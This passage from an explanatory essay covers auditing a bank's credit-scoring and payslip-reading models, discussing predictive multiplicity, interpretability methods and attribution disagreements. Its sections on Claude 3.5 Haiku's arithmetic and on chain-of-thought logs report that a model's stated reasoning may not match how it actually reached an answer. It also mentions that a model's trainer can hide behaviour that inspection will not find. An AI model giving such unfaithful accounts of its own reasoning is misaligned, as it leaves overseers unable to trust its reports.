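The gradient, written ∇, measures how steeply the log probability changes as the internal values change. If two prompts with the same meaning have very different internal values, the probability of an answer can also differ a lot between them. The paper derives an upper limit on this difference, which shows that large changes are possible but not how common they are. The limit rose and fell with an existing measure of sensitivity. The template around a question affected the raw scores more than the question itself did, so the bank has reason to re-test its payslip reader after even a small edit to the standing instructions.

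Formatting that a person would never notice can also affect decisions. In one part of DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian renamed identifiers and rearranged the layout of machine-readable inputs without changing their content. The effect on one automated check's decisions was 10 percentage points larger than on another's, after allowing for each check's ordinary variation between repeats. Nobody had established the correct decisions in these cases, so the result concerns only the checks' sensitivity to formatting.

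The bank could run a similar test by tilting, cropping and recompressing images of archived payslips and counting how often the income it reads from them changes. A deterministic reader makes this test much easier to interpret, because any change in the result must come from the change in the image.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Even with a perfectly clear payslip and no leakage, the applicant's score depends on which model the bank happened to train. Models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions about individuals, which Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun call predictive multiplicity (*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, 2019).

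One example uses 100 data points, which could stand for 100 past borrowers described by two yes-or-no features, with 25 borrowers for each combination.

| Borrowers' features | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Second only | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| First only | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
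| Both | Defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is wrong about one group of 25 borrowers, so all four are 75% accurate, and no other model of the same simple type does better. Any two of them disagree about 50 borrowers. For every borrower, at least one model would approve the loan and at least one would refuse it. Because the models are equally accurate, the bank can't use accuracy to choose between those decisions.

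Marx and colleagues define two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction could change under some competing model, which is 100% here. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the bank switched to one particular competitor, which is 50%. They also prove a limit on discrepancy:

$$\delta_\epsilon \leq 2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$$

Here δ is the discrepancy, R is the error rate of the bank's current model and ε is how much higher a competing model's error rate may be. If two models give opposite yes-or-no answers about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is smaller for more accurate models. In the example, both error rates are 25%, and the disagreement reaches the limit of 50%.

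Marx and colleagues studied COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffended. They found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from the best one for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of these similarly accurate models was used. These figures come from simple models in criminal justice, so a bank would need to measure the rates for its own models.

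A cut-off can also hide conflicts between models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, but one person's estimated risk is 9.3% under the first and 40.0% under the second. A lender that refuses anyone above 50% would make the same decisions with either model, but with a 20% cut-off it would approve this person under the first model and refuse them under the second.

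Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by training the same type of model many times on different random samples of the same data. When they trained 100 logistic regressions on COMPAS, the models agreed completely about one person and split almost evenly over another. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the trained models agree about a given person:

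$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other. Suppose the bank trained its scoring model 100 times in this way, and 54 of the models approved the applicant while 46 refused. The self-consistency would be 1 − (2 × 46 × 54)/(100 × 99), or about 0.50, so two models picked at random would agree about this applicant about half the time.

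The bank trained only one model, with one seed, and that model happened to be among the 46. Re-running it, reading its log or retraining it with the same seed would not reveal that a slight majority of equally good models would have approved the loan.

Every cut-off separates people who are almost the same, and an applicant 0.02 below the line was always going to be a close case. But multiplicity can also affect people who appear well clear of the line, like the person whose risk is 9.3% in one model and 40.0% in another. Nobody can identify these people from a single model's score.

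Cooper and colleagues found that these cases can be common. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in COMPAS had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. In another standard dataset, on income, most people were above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

Their remedy is to train many models and make no automatic decision when self-consistency is too low. With a threshold of 0.75, at least 86 of the bank's 100 models would have to agree, so this application would go to an employee. In the income data, predictions for the people the system set aside would have been wrong nearly 40% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest. But a bank might have to set aside many applications. With random forests on COMPAS, the simplest version would have set aside almost half the people.

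Cooper and colleagues point out that high self-consistency isn't the same as correctness. If all 100 models learned from records containing the same mistake, they could all give the same wrong answer.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Cooper and colleagues consider arbitrary predictions intuitively unfair and a serious problem for the legitimacy of automated decisions. There is an opposing philosophical argument that a single arbitrary refusal doesn't wrong the person refused.

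The argument begins with what "arbitrary" could mean. The applicant can't complain that the bank followed no rule, because the frozen model is a rule that gives the same result whenever the bank applies it to the same data. The most plausible complaint is that the rule serves the bank's aims badly. The bank wants borrowers who repay, but its model rejects some of them for reasons unrelated to repayment. However, the bank has no duty to applicants to pursue its profits efficiently, so if it loses good customers by using a poor model, the applicants it rejects are unlucky but haven't been wronged.

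There are exceptions. A refusal based on race wrongs the applicant because it is discriminatory, whether or not it is arbitrary. A lender that announces its criteria and then ignores them may also wrong people who relied on the announcement. The invented bank could come close to this if it says publicly that it lends based on ability to repay but lets a random seed decide many borderline cases.

The argument changes when many lenders make the same arbitrary decision, which can happen if they all buy the same model or train separate models on the same data. A person refused by one bank can try another, but if every bank refuses, they lose access to an important part of life. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even a rule that serves the lenders' aims might not be enough.

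If five banks each trained their own model, and each model independently had a 46% chance of refusing the applicant, the chance that all five refused would be about 2%. If all five bought the same frozen model, they would all refuse. If the whole industry used that model, one unlucky draw would shut the applicant out of every bank. One proposed remedy is to add some randomness to the decisions, so that the same people don't lose out everywhere.

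This reasoning applies best to private lenders, who can largely choose their own criteria. A public benefits office has to apply criteria set by law, so someone who meets them but is refused because of a random seed has lost something they were entitled to.

### Whether determinism hides the variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to deterministic inference itself, arguing that always returning the same answer hides how uncertain the model is and how often it would fail. They report that models that seem perfectly reliable on standard wording fail a substantial share of the time when the wording changes, and that some rare, dangerous outputs appear only when testers draw many samples. They would prefer systems to keep probabilities stable across hardware and meaning stable across small changes, rather than reproduce outputs bit for bit.

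A model reading a smudged payslip might give 3,200 a probability of 51% and 3,280 a probability of 48%. If the log contains only the answer, 3,200, this reading looks the same as one with a probability of 99.9%.

This is a good objection to relying on a single output but a weaker one to determinism, because the bank can still measure the variation in a deterministic system. The system still computes the probabilities, and the bank can log them. It can send cases with close probabilities to an employee, though it should first check how well the probabilities predict actual mistakes. It can also draw 100 answers at temperature 1 using 100 recorded seeds, then repeat the whole experiment exactly.

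Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, some scientific audits and regression testing (re-running old cases after a change to see what else has changed). Suppose an engineer edits the reader's instructions and 40 of 1,000 archived readings come out differently. If the reader is deterministic, the edit caused all 40 changes. If its output also varies from run to run, some of those readings might have changed anyway, and the engineer would need many more runs to find out how many.

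Fixed outputs also help the bank treat its applicants equally. If the model's reading of a document varied at random, the same smudged payslip could lead to a refusal on Monday and an approval on Tuesday, and people who reapplied often enough would have an advantage. A bank can avoid this by applying one frozen model to all its applicants. This is compatible with the argument about industry-wide exclusion, because different banks can freeze different models.

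The bank could therefore keep its frozen model and still record, next to the score of 0.58, that 54 of 100 retrained models would have approved the loan. This would give an employee a reason to review the file before the refusal letter went out, although the count wouldn't show which of the applicant's details made the models disagree.

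## Inspectability: why reading every number does not explain a model

To find out what made the retrained models disagree, the engineer could start by opening the bank's own scoring model and reading it. The scoring model is fully inspectable, since its code, weights and intermediate values are all open to view. It is tempting to conclude that the bank understands it. The reasoning runs like this:

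1. The bank can read every weight and every line of code.
2. The pipeline is deterministic, so the bank can also recompute and read every intermediate value of any run.
3. If people can read all of something, they can understand it.
4. So the bank understands the model.

The third premise, which people rarely state, is the weak one. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) observes that people sometimes equate seeing a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

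Even ordinary software can be readable without being understood. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, built the same model with two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about, although anyone could have read the code.

### What a complete trace supplies

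Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, for instance that a program sorts names alphabetically. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, including what the parts do and how they interact. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on the hardware and data used. A person can have any one of these without the others.

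Run transparency can reveal faults that the algorithm and the code do not. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data. This can happen even when the algorithm and the code are perfect, so finding the fault requires knowledge of the hardware and the stored data in that run. The bank has a similar problem when a different type of GPU changes a reading.

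A complete trace of application 48213 would contain every input, weight, sum and intermediate value up to the 0.58. It would give the engineer full run transparency. It would also give some structural knowledge, because it would show which values feed into which.

Reading every number in a model does not provide functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm the model carries out. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms. Engineers know the one that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody wrote the one that the trained weights carry out. A person could follow an input through every unit of a neural network and still not know why the network gets the answer right, or how much each unit contributed.

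In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the ones that bear on what the person is trying to find out. By this definition, the score can be opaque to the applicant but not to the engineer. Whether a complete trace removes the opacity depends on what counts as relevant, because the trace contains the value of unit 40 but doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what the unit is for.

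Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that people can already study a finished calculation from its code and logs for as long as they like, so speed isn't the obstacle. The number of steps does make checking difficult. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so a person who checked one every second would need about 250 years to verify a single token of the applicant's income. Even then, the person might not see how the steps work together.

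### A network with two units

The difference between following the steps and seeing what they achieve shows up even in a tiny network, with two inputs and two internal units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The max function keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Many real networks use it. Suppose a bank gives this network the monthly income an applicant wrote on the form and the income on the payslip, both in thousands. If the form shows 3 and the payslip shows 5, the trace is:

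- x₁ − x₂ = −2, so h₁ = 0
- x₂ − x₁ = 2, so h₂ = 2
- y = 0 + 2 = 2

This trace is complete, but it fits many descriptions of the network. The network might subtract the first number from the second, subtract 1 from the smaller number, or always return 2. Tracing (5, 3) also gives 2, which rules out the first description but not the other two. More traces would rule out more descriptions, but the possible inputs are unlimited.

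The two differences are the same size with opposite signs, so at most one is positive. The unit that receives the positive one passes it on unchanged, and the other unit contributes zero. So y is the gap between the two numbers, |x₁ − x₂|, for every pair, including those nobody has run.

The network computes the distance between its two inputs. Neither the weights nor the trace contains that description, so a person has to think of it and prove that it fits. They can then predict that (103, 105) will give 2. They can also see that the network treats an applicant who overstated their income exactly like one who understated it by the same amount. A bank would want to know this before using the network to look for fraud, but the trace of (3, 5) doesn't show it.

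One trace can also mislead the engineer about what each part does. If the engineer deletes h₁ and runs (3, 5) again, the output is still 2, so h₁ looks useless, but deleting it changes the output for (5, 3) from 2 to 0.

### Why this gets harder with size

Each combination of active and inactive units gives its own formula. Apart from ties, the tiny network has only two combinations, because either one unit is active or the other is. With 20 inputs, a network with ten such units can have 1,024 combinations, and one with a hundred units can have more than anyone could list. The bank's engineer can't understand the scoring model by working through them one by one.

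Another difficulty is that the individual units of a trained network often don't stand for anything a person would recognise. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes many units as polysemantic, meaning that each one represents a mixture of unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect this happens because a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several units, an arrangement called superposition.

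Suppose the payslip reader had only two units to represent three facts about a payslip. It could use (1, 0) for weekly pay, (0, 1) for a foreign currency and (1, 1) for handwriting. Someone who sees the first unit at 1 can't tell whether the payslip is weekly or handwritten. Reading both units helps, but a weekly payslip in a foreign currency also produces (1, 1). The model would still do well in training if such payslips were rare. An engineer who looked only at typed payslips might label the first unit "weekly pay", and the label would be wrong for handwritten ones.

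### A processor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether enough data and good statistics would reveal the structure of a system that engineers already understood. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in an early home computer called the Apple I, the way neuroscientists study a brain.

Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The processor is deterministic, and the researchers could alter any part of it. They simulated ten seconds each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

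Engineering students learn a good description of the processor. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard analyses would lead towards this description.

| Analysis | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
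|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Jam each transistor "on" and see whether the game starts | 1,560 transistors stopped all three games; 186 stopped only one | The 186 do general jobs, such as helping to add, and are not specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few followed brightness closely | The five examples shown had no direct connection with brightness |
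| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Check whether past activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real influences | It missed a real influence in Pitfall and reported a false one in Donkey Kong |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Little insight into how the processor handles information |

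None of these analyses revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Several could have misled a researcher who didn't already know the chip into announcing the discovery of a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. The mistake is like calling h₁ useless after testing it only on (3, 5).

Jonas and Kording discuss several objections to their study. Processors differ from brains in many ways, and the two researchers applied the methods naively. They also studied a complicated behaviour, starting a game, which involves many operations at once. Jamming a transistor would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Better theory would also have helped, since anyone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for one. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current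 approaches.

These objections are a good reason not to despair of understanding complex systems, but they don't show that reading everything is enough. Jonas and Kording could already read everything and still lacked ideas about what to look for and experiments that could test those ideas.

It isn't clear whether a trained model should be easier or harder to understand than the 6502 processor. People designed the 6502 in modules with names and purposes, which gave it a tidy description that a trained model may not have. But an engineer can calculate how a tiny change in any of a model's internal values would affect its output, which isn't possible with a switch that is either on or off.

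### Finding better parts to read

The best argument for inspection is that reading a model's numbers can lead to understanding if researchers first work out which parts to read. The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by describing the internal steps of trained networks in terms people can follow. Ameisen and colleagues use a six-stage method to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model arrived at one particular token.

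1. They train a substitute for part of the model. Besides attention, each layer of a language model usually has a component called an MLP, which processes the values at each token position separately. The substitute learns to imitate the MLPs using its own units, called features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, it had up to 30 million of them. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda S$$

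Here y is the MLP's real output at layer ℓ, ŷ is the imitation, S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

2. They give each important feature a label, based on the texts in which it is active.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add back whatever the substitute got wrong, so that its output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the scaling factors used in normalisation.
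4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. With those parts frozen, a contribution is the source feature's activity a multiplied by a fixed weight w, and the contributions simply add up. A feature with activity 2 and weight 0.5 adds 1.0 to a later feature, and one with activity 3 and weight −0.2 takes away 0.6, which leaves 0.4.
5. They remove the features and connections that barely affect the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain.
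6. They test the graph by strengthening or suppressing a feature's pattern in the original model and checking whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The tests are necessary because a substitute can give the right output through different steps from the original's. For example, a substitute for the distance network could find the larger number, find the smaller one and subtract. It would give the same answer for every input, but its steps would not be the ones the network uses. The features in Ameisen and colleagues' substitute can also send their output directly to any later layer, so a calculation that the model does in two stages could appear in the graph as one. They report that their tests generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

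In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with an open bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start at the words Digital, Analytics and Group and lead through features for saying each word's first letter in the right position. The word National hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model directs its attention, which their method holds fixed and so can't explain.

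### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One was approximate: features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

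The researchers also asked the model how it had worked this out. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way. If the bank's engineer asked the payslip reader how it arrived at 3,200, the reply could also describe a sensible method that the model hadn't used.

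The addition graph is a success for inspection because it identifies both paths, which a full trace of the same sum would have contained only as unlabelled numbers among billions of others. But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model did.

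Ameisen and colleagues report that, before the corrections in stage 3, their best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This figure is easy to confuse with the quarter above, but it measures only whether the outputs match, not whether anyone understood how the model produced them.

The work is also slow. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people need a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per payslip, analysing Westpac's 32,000 payslips a week would take 2,400 people working full time. The bank could realistically study only a few disputed or typical readings. The post also says, about language models in general, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

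### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Research published in 2026 offers a cheaper way to look inside. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turn a model's internal values into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the internal values h would alter the values at the final layer, and average the result over positions in a thousand prompts:

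$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_{\ell}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies the internal values from a single run by J, then applies the model's usual last step, which converts final values into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones those internal values would tend to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts.

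In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the text the model was writing.

The researchers also tested whether the words in the lens affect what the model does. They told the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". This is much better evidence than the brightness measurements on the 6502, where a transistor's activity could follow the brightness of the screen without any direct connection to it.

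A larger version of this experiment compared two parts of the model's representation of a concept. The part that the lens can read accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

Outside researchers have checked some of this, and Anthropic published their views in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. His replication is useful to a bank that runs its own payslip reader.

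### What the lens leaves out

The lens covers a small part of what happens inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues found that the patterns it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in internal values at any layer. When they suppressed those patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, these patterns are not involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts.

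An empty reading could therefore mislead an auditor. In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage set in the past. It chose a verb in the right tense, so it was using the fact that the passage was set in the past, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the question asked when the events took place. A model that reads payslips could similarly use the applicant's surname or employer without any related word appearing in the lens.

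A model can also hold the same information in more than one form. In the *External commentary*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a test in which the researchers swapped the model's internal representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it was processing Spanish text. When asked what language the text was in, the model output "French", but it still continued the text in Spanish. Someone who found and changed that one representation might have wrongly thought they controlled how the model handled the language.

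The basic lens can also detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. It needs a vocabulary, which the bank's scoring model doesn't have because it outputs a number. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but with many false positives. He doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important, and says almost no existing interpretability technique could.

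Better tools may overcome some of these limits, but cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

A single disputed reading is easier to investigate. Suppose the payslip shows basic pay of 3,200 and total pay of 3,280, and the lens shows "basic" just before the model gives the income. The engineer could swap in the pattern for "total" and run the same payslip again. If the answer changed to 3,280, that would be good evidence that the model had selected between the two boxes rather than misread a digit. This would partly explain how 3,200 reached the scoring model, but the engineer would still have to find out how much the income affected the score of 0.58.

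## Explaining one decision

The trace records only the run with an income of 3,200, so it can't show how much the income affected the score of 0.58. To find out, the engineer can change the income and run the scoring model again. An explanation of what the score depended on also has to cover applications nobody submitted, such as an otherwise identical one with an income of 3,600.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, distinguish lineage, which returns the source records behind an output, from attribution, which estimates which inputs influenced it. They prefer lineage because a lineage query has a definite answer, while an attribution estimate can be unstable. They wrote the paper for Duo Dimensio, which promotes models with built-in lineage. But the lineage of this refusal, like that of an approval, would list a payslip,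 some debts and a credit policy without showing how much each mattered.

### Changing one input at a time

In a deterministic pipeline, one re-run with only the income changed is enough to isolate its effect on the score.

Suppose the applicant pays 500 a month on existing debts. The engineer tries a higher income, lower debt payments, and then both.

| Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Score | Decision |
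|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 500 | 0.58 | Decline |
| 3,600 | 500 | 0.59 | Decline |
| 3,200 | 300 | 0.59 | Decline |
| 3,600 | 300 | 0.64 | Approve |

An engineer who tested only single changes could truthfully tell the applicant that neither owing 200 less a month nor earning 400 more would have led to approval. The applicant would not learn that the two changes together would have been enough. The inputs interact, so each change adds 0.01 alone but 0.05 once the other is in place.

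Real credit models can learn interactions like this. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a research summary from the US non-profit FinRegLab, gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal a much higher risk of default when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. Finding interactions takes more runs because there are many combinations to test. A model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs, and one with 300 has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three.

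The engineer must also choose where in the pipeline to make the change. The repayment on the new loan is 800 a month, a 0.25 share of the 3,200 income. If the engineer enters 3,600 before the feature code runs, the code recalculates the share as 0.22. If the engineer changes the income only at the scoring model, the share stays at 0.25 and the model scores an applicant who could not exist. The model learned from real borrowers, so that score may mean very little.

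The same method can show whether a misread payslip mattered. If the payslip shows 3,280, the engineer can enter that figure and rerun the later stages. A second refusal would show that the misreading didn't change the decision.

An engineer can test whether a different input would have changed a random pipeline's decision, provided she can repeat the random draws. Suppose a model reads incomes from scanned payslips at temperature 1, and the engineer wants to know whether a sharper scan would have changed the reading. With new random numbers, a different income could come from the scan or from the draw. The method in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore reuses the random numbers from the original run, which the software can regenerate. If the sharper scan makes the original token more likely relative to every alternative, the new run will pick that token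 again.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a counterfactual of this kind from an intervention. An intervention changes the scan and draws new random numbers, so it shows what the model tends to do with sharper scans, but not what it would have done in the applicant's run. The paper also gives a way to infer random numbers that could have produced an existing text, which could help if nobody saved the seed.

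### Dividing the credit between two inputs

The score with both changes is 0.06 higher than the original, and the applicant might ask how much of that difference comes from income. One common answer is the Shapley value, which game theorists have used since 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. It makes the changes in every possible order and averages what each one adds. If v is the score after the changes in brackets, then

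$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{income}) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{debt})]$$

$$= \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 - 0.58) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 - 0.59) = 0.03$$

Income adds 0.01 if it changes first and 0.05 if it changes last, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.03. The figures for debt are the same, so its Shapley value is also 0.03, and the two add up to the full 0.06.

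The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the difference between two cases, but it doesn't measure what a single change would do for the applicant. The higher income had a Shapley value of 0.03, which added to the original score of 0.58 gives 0.61, enough for approval. With the higher income alone, however, the actual score was 0.59.

The values also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The calculation above uses someone who earns 3,600 and pays 300 on debts. If the engineer instead chose someone who earns 3,200, as the applicant does, and pays 300, the calculation would attribute the whole difference of 0.01 to debt.

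With 20 inputs, an exact calculation needs the score for over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a random sample. A bank that wants to give the applicant the same explanation twice therefore has to record the seed and the comparison it used.

### Stating what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned 3,600 a month and paid 300 on existing debts. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to follow this, and the bank can verify it by running the model once with those figures.

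There are usually many such statements. Because 0.64 is well above the cut-off, smaller changes to both inputs, or some other pair of changes, might have been enough. Someone has to decide which statement to report. The numerically smallest change might be one the applicant can't make, such as having held the same job for longer.

Even correct counterfactuals can mislead the person who receives them. FinRegLab points out that a borrower who learns that the combination of late payments and a high mortgage balance counted against them might pay down the mortgage first and miss payments on other loans. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the applicant's chance of repaying. Someone who clears a debt by borrowing from a relative may get a better score without being any more likely to repay. The bank may also have retrained the model or moved the cut-off by the time the applicant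 returns.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods, including those based on Shapley values, score how much each input contributed to one output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

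Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets, one of which covered 1,000 German loan applicants. Their simplest measure is the overlap between the k most important inputs under methods A and B:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

If two explanation methods each list five inputs and three appear on both lists, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same order or the same sign. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on the German loan dataset, perhaps because it has 20 inputs and COMPAS has seven. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

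Disagreement can arise even with a simple model. Suppose another lender's score starts at 0.36, rises by 0.1 for each thousand of monthly income and falls by 0.2 for each thousand of monthly debt payments. This applicant, who earns 3.2 thousand a month and pays 0.5 thousand toward debt, again scores 0.58. The average borrower earns 3.0 thousand and pays 0.1 thousand.

| Method | Income | Debt payments | Which input looks more important |
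|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: effect of each extra thousand | 0.10 | −0.20 | Debt |
| Gradient times input: what each term puts into the score | 0.32 | −0.10 | Income |
| Shapley value, compared with the average borrower | 0.02 | −0.08 | Debt |

All three calculations are correct, and anyone can read the whole model. They give different answers because "which input mattered most?" could mean at least three things.

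Sarpong and Commey (2026), who defend attribution, write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method depends on mathematical choices its users rarely see, such as which case to compare the input with and what counts as an absent input. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a mistake, because each is correct under its own assumptions. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of desirable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

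Whether an explanation mentions a sensitive input can depend on what "absent" means. Suppose a model uses only income, and outputs 0.70 for people with high incomes and 0.50 for people with low incomes. Half the applicants are in each group, so the average is 0.60. Everyone with a low income lives in the north of the city, and everyone else lives in the south. A northern applicant, who is 0.10 below the average, wants to know how much of that shortfall is due to their district.

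One version of the Shapley value fills in absent inputs from other applicants, even if the combination is unrealistic. It gives the district zero, which correctly shows that the model never uses it, but it requires scoring northerners with high incomes, and there aren't any. Another version fills in only values that occur together in the data. The district is then as informative as the income, so each gets 0.05 of the shortfall. An auditor needs the first version to find out whether the model uses the district, and the second to find out whether living in the north goes with lower scores.

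This defence explains a lot of the disagreement, including some contradictory signs. An income of 3,200 counts in the applicant's favour when compared with an average of 3,000, and against them when compared with 3,600. But the defence also leaves the bank free to choose its method, and if it can choose after a complaint arrives, it can pick whichever gives the most convenient reason. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the assumptions behind it. The bank would do better still to fix those assumptions before the first application and log them with each explanation. Sarpong and Commey also note that someone can manipulate an attribution almost at will while barely changing the prediction, and reporting the assumptions would not necessarily expose this.

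Some tools are also worse than others at identifying the inputs behind a decision. FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford tested open-source tools and products from seven vendors on four credit card models, the most complex of which had several hundred inputs. They changed the inputs that each tool had named as reasons for a refusal. With the best tools, these changes moved the prediction more than changes to random inputs or to inputs closely related to the named ones. With the worst, the prediction sometimes moved in an unexpected direction, and changing other inputs had more effect.

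The better tools also tended to agree with each other more, especially once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as by combining payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late into one category. No tool was best at every task. FinRegLab receives funding from the industry it studied, including from JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation, but a bank or an auditor could repeat its test.

### Written reasoning as a log entry

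Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the bank replaced its scoring model with a language model that read the whole application, wrote a page of reasoning and then decided. The log would accurately record what the model wrote, but the page might not faithfully explain the decision, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when its internal steps were different.

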